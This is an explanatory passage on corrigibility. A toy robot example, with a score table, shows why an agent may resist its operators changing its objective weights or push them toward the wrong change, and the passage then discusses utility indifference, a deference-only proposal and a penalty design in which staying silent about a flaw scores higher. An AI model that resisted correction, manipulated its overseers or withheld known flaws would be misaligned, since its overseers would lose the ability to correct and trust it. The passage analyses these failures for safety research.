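The agent may also have a preference about who changes its weights. Suppose the robot has two policies. Each day, the fast one scores 10 for parcels and 2 for comfort, and the gentle one scores 4 for parcels and 9 for comfort. The operators plan to reverse the current weights.

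| Weights (parcels, comfort) | Fast policy | Gentle policy |
|---|---|---|
| Now: 0.7, 0.3 | 7.6 | 5.5 |
| After the change: 0.3, 0.7 | 4.4 | 7.5 |

After the change, the robot will follow the gentle policy. If it judges that future by its present weights, it expects to lose 2.1 points a day, so it has a reason to avoid the operators. *Why Corrigibility is Hard and Important* compares this to a person refusing a pill that would make them want to commit murder. Most goals are easier to achieve if nobody can change them.

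The robot could instead judge each day by the weights in force on that day. The planned change would then lower its best score only from 7.6 to 7.5. But the robot would gain by persuading the operators to put all the weight on parcels, because the fast policy would then score 10. An agent that can influence its weights may therefore resist a change or encourage the wrong one.

Both problems become possible when an agent can plan and its plans include the people who control it. The simple reweighting agents described earlier don't have these problems because they can't predict or influence their operators.

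In 2010, Stuart Armstrong proposed compensating the agent for the change, an idea called utility indifference. An extra 2.1 points a day would make the robot indifferent, so it would have no reason to resist, but also no reason to keep the controls working. Nayebi objects that such methods don't ensure that an agent is honest or that the agents it creates will accept correction.

A more radical option is to remove the competing goals. Wilbin describes Max Harms's proposal to train AI with only one objective, deferring to human control, and no moral values of its own. Such an agent would have no other goal to protect from its operators, but it would also have no reason to refuse a harmful request from them.

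The 2026 workshop version of Nayebi's paper adds a penalty to the low-impact utility if the assistant causes a change in its own utilities or weights, compared with what would have happened if it had done nothing. If the designers were going to change the weights anyway, the assistant is penalized for stopping them but not for letting them proceed. But if it reports a flaw in its weights and the designers respond by fixing them, the assistant has caused the change and is penalized. Silence counts as truthful in this design, so the assistant may score higher by not mentioning the flaw.
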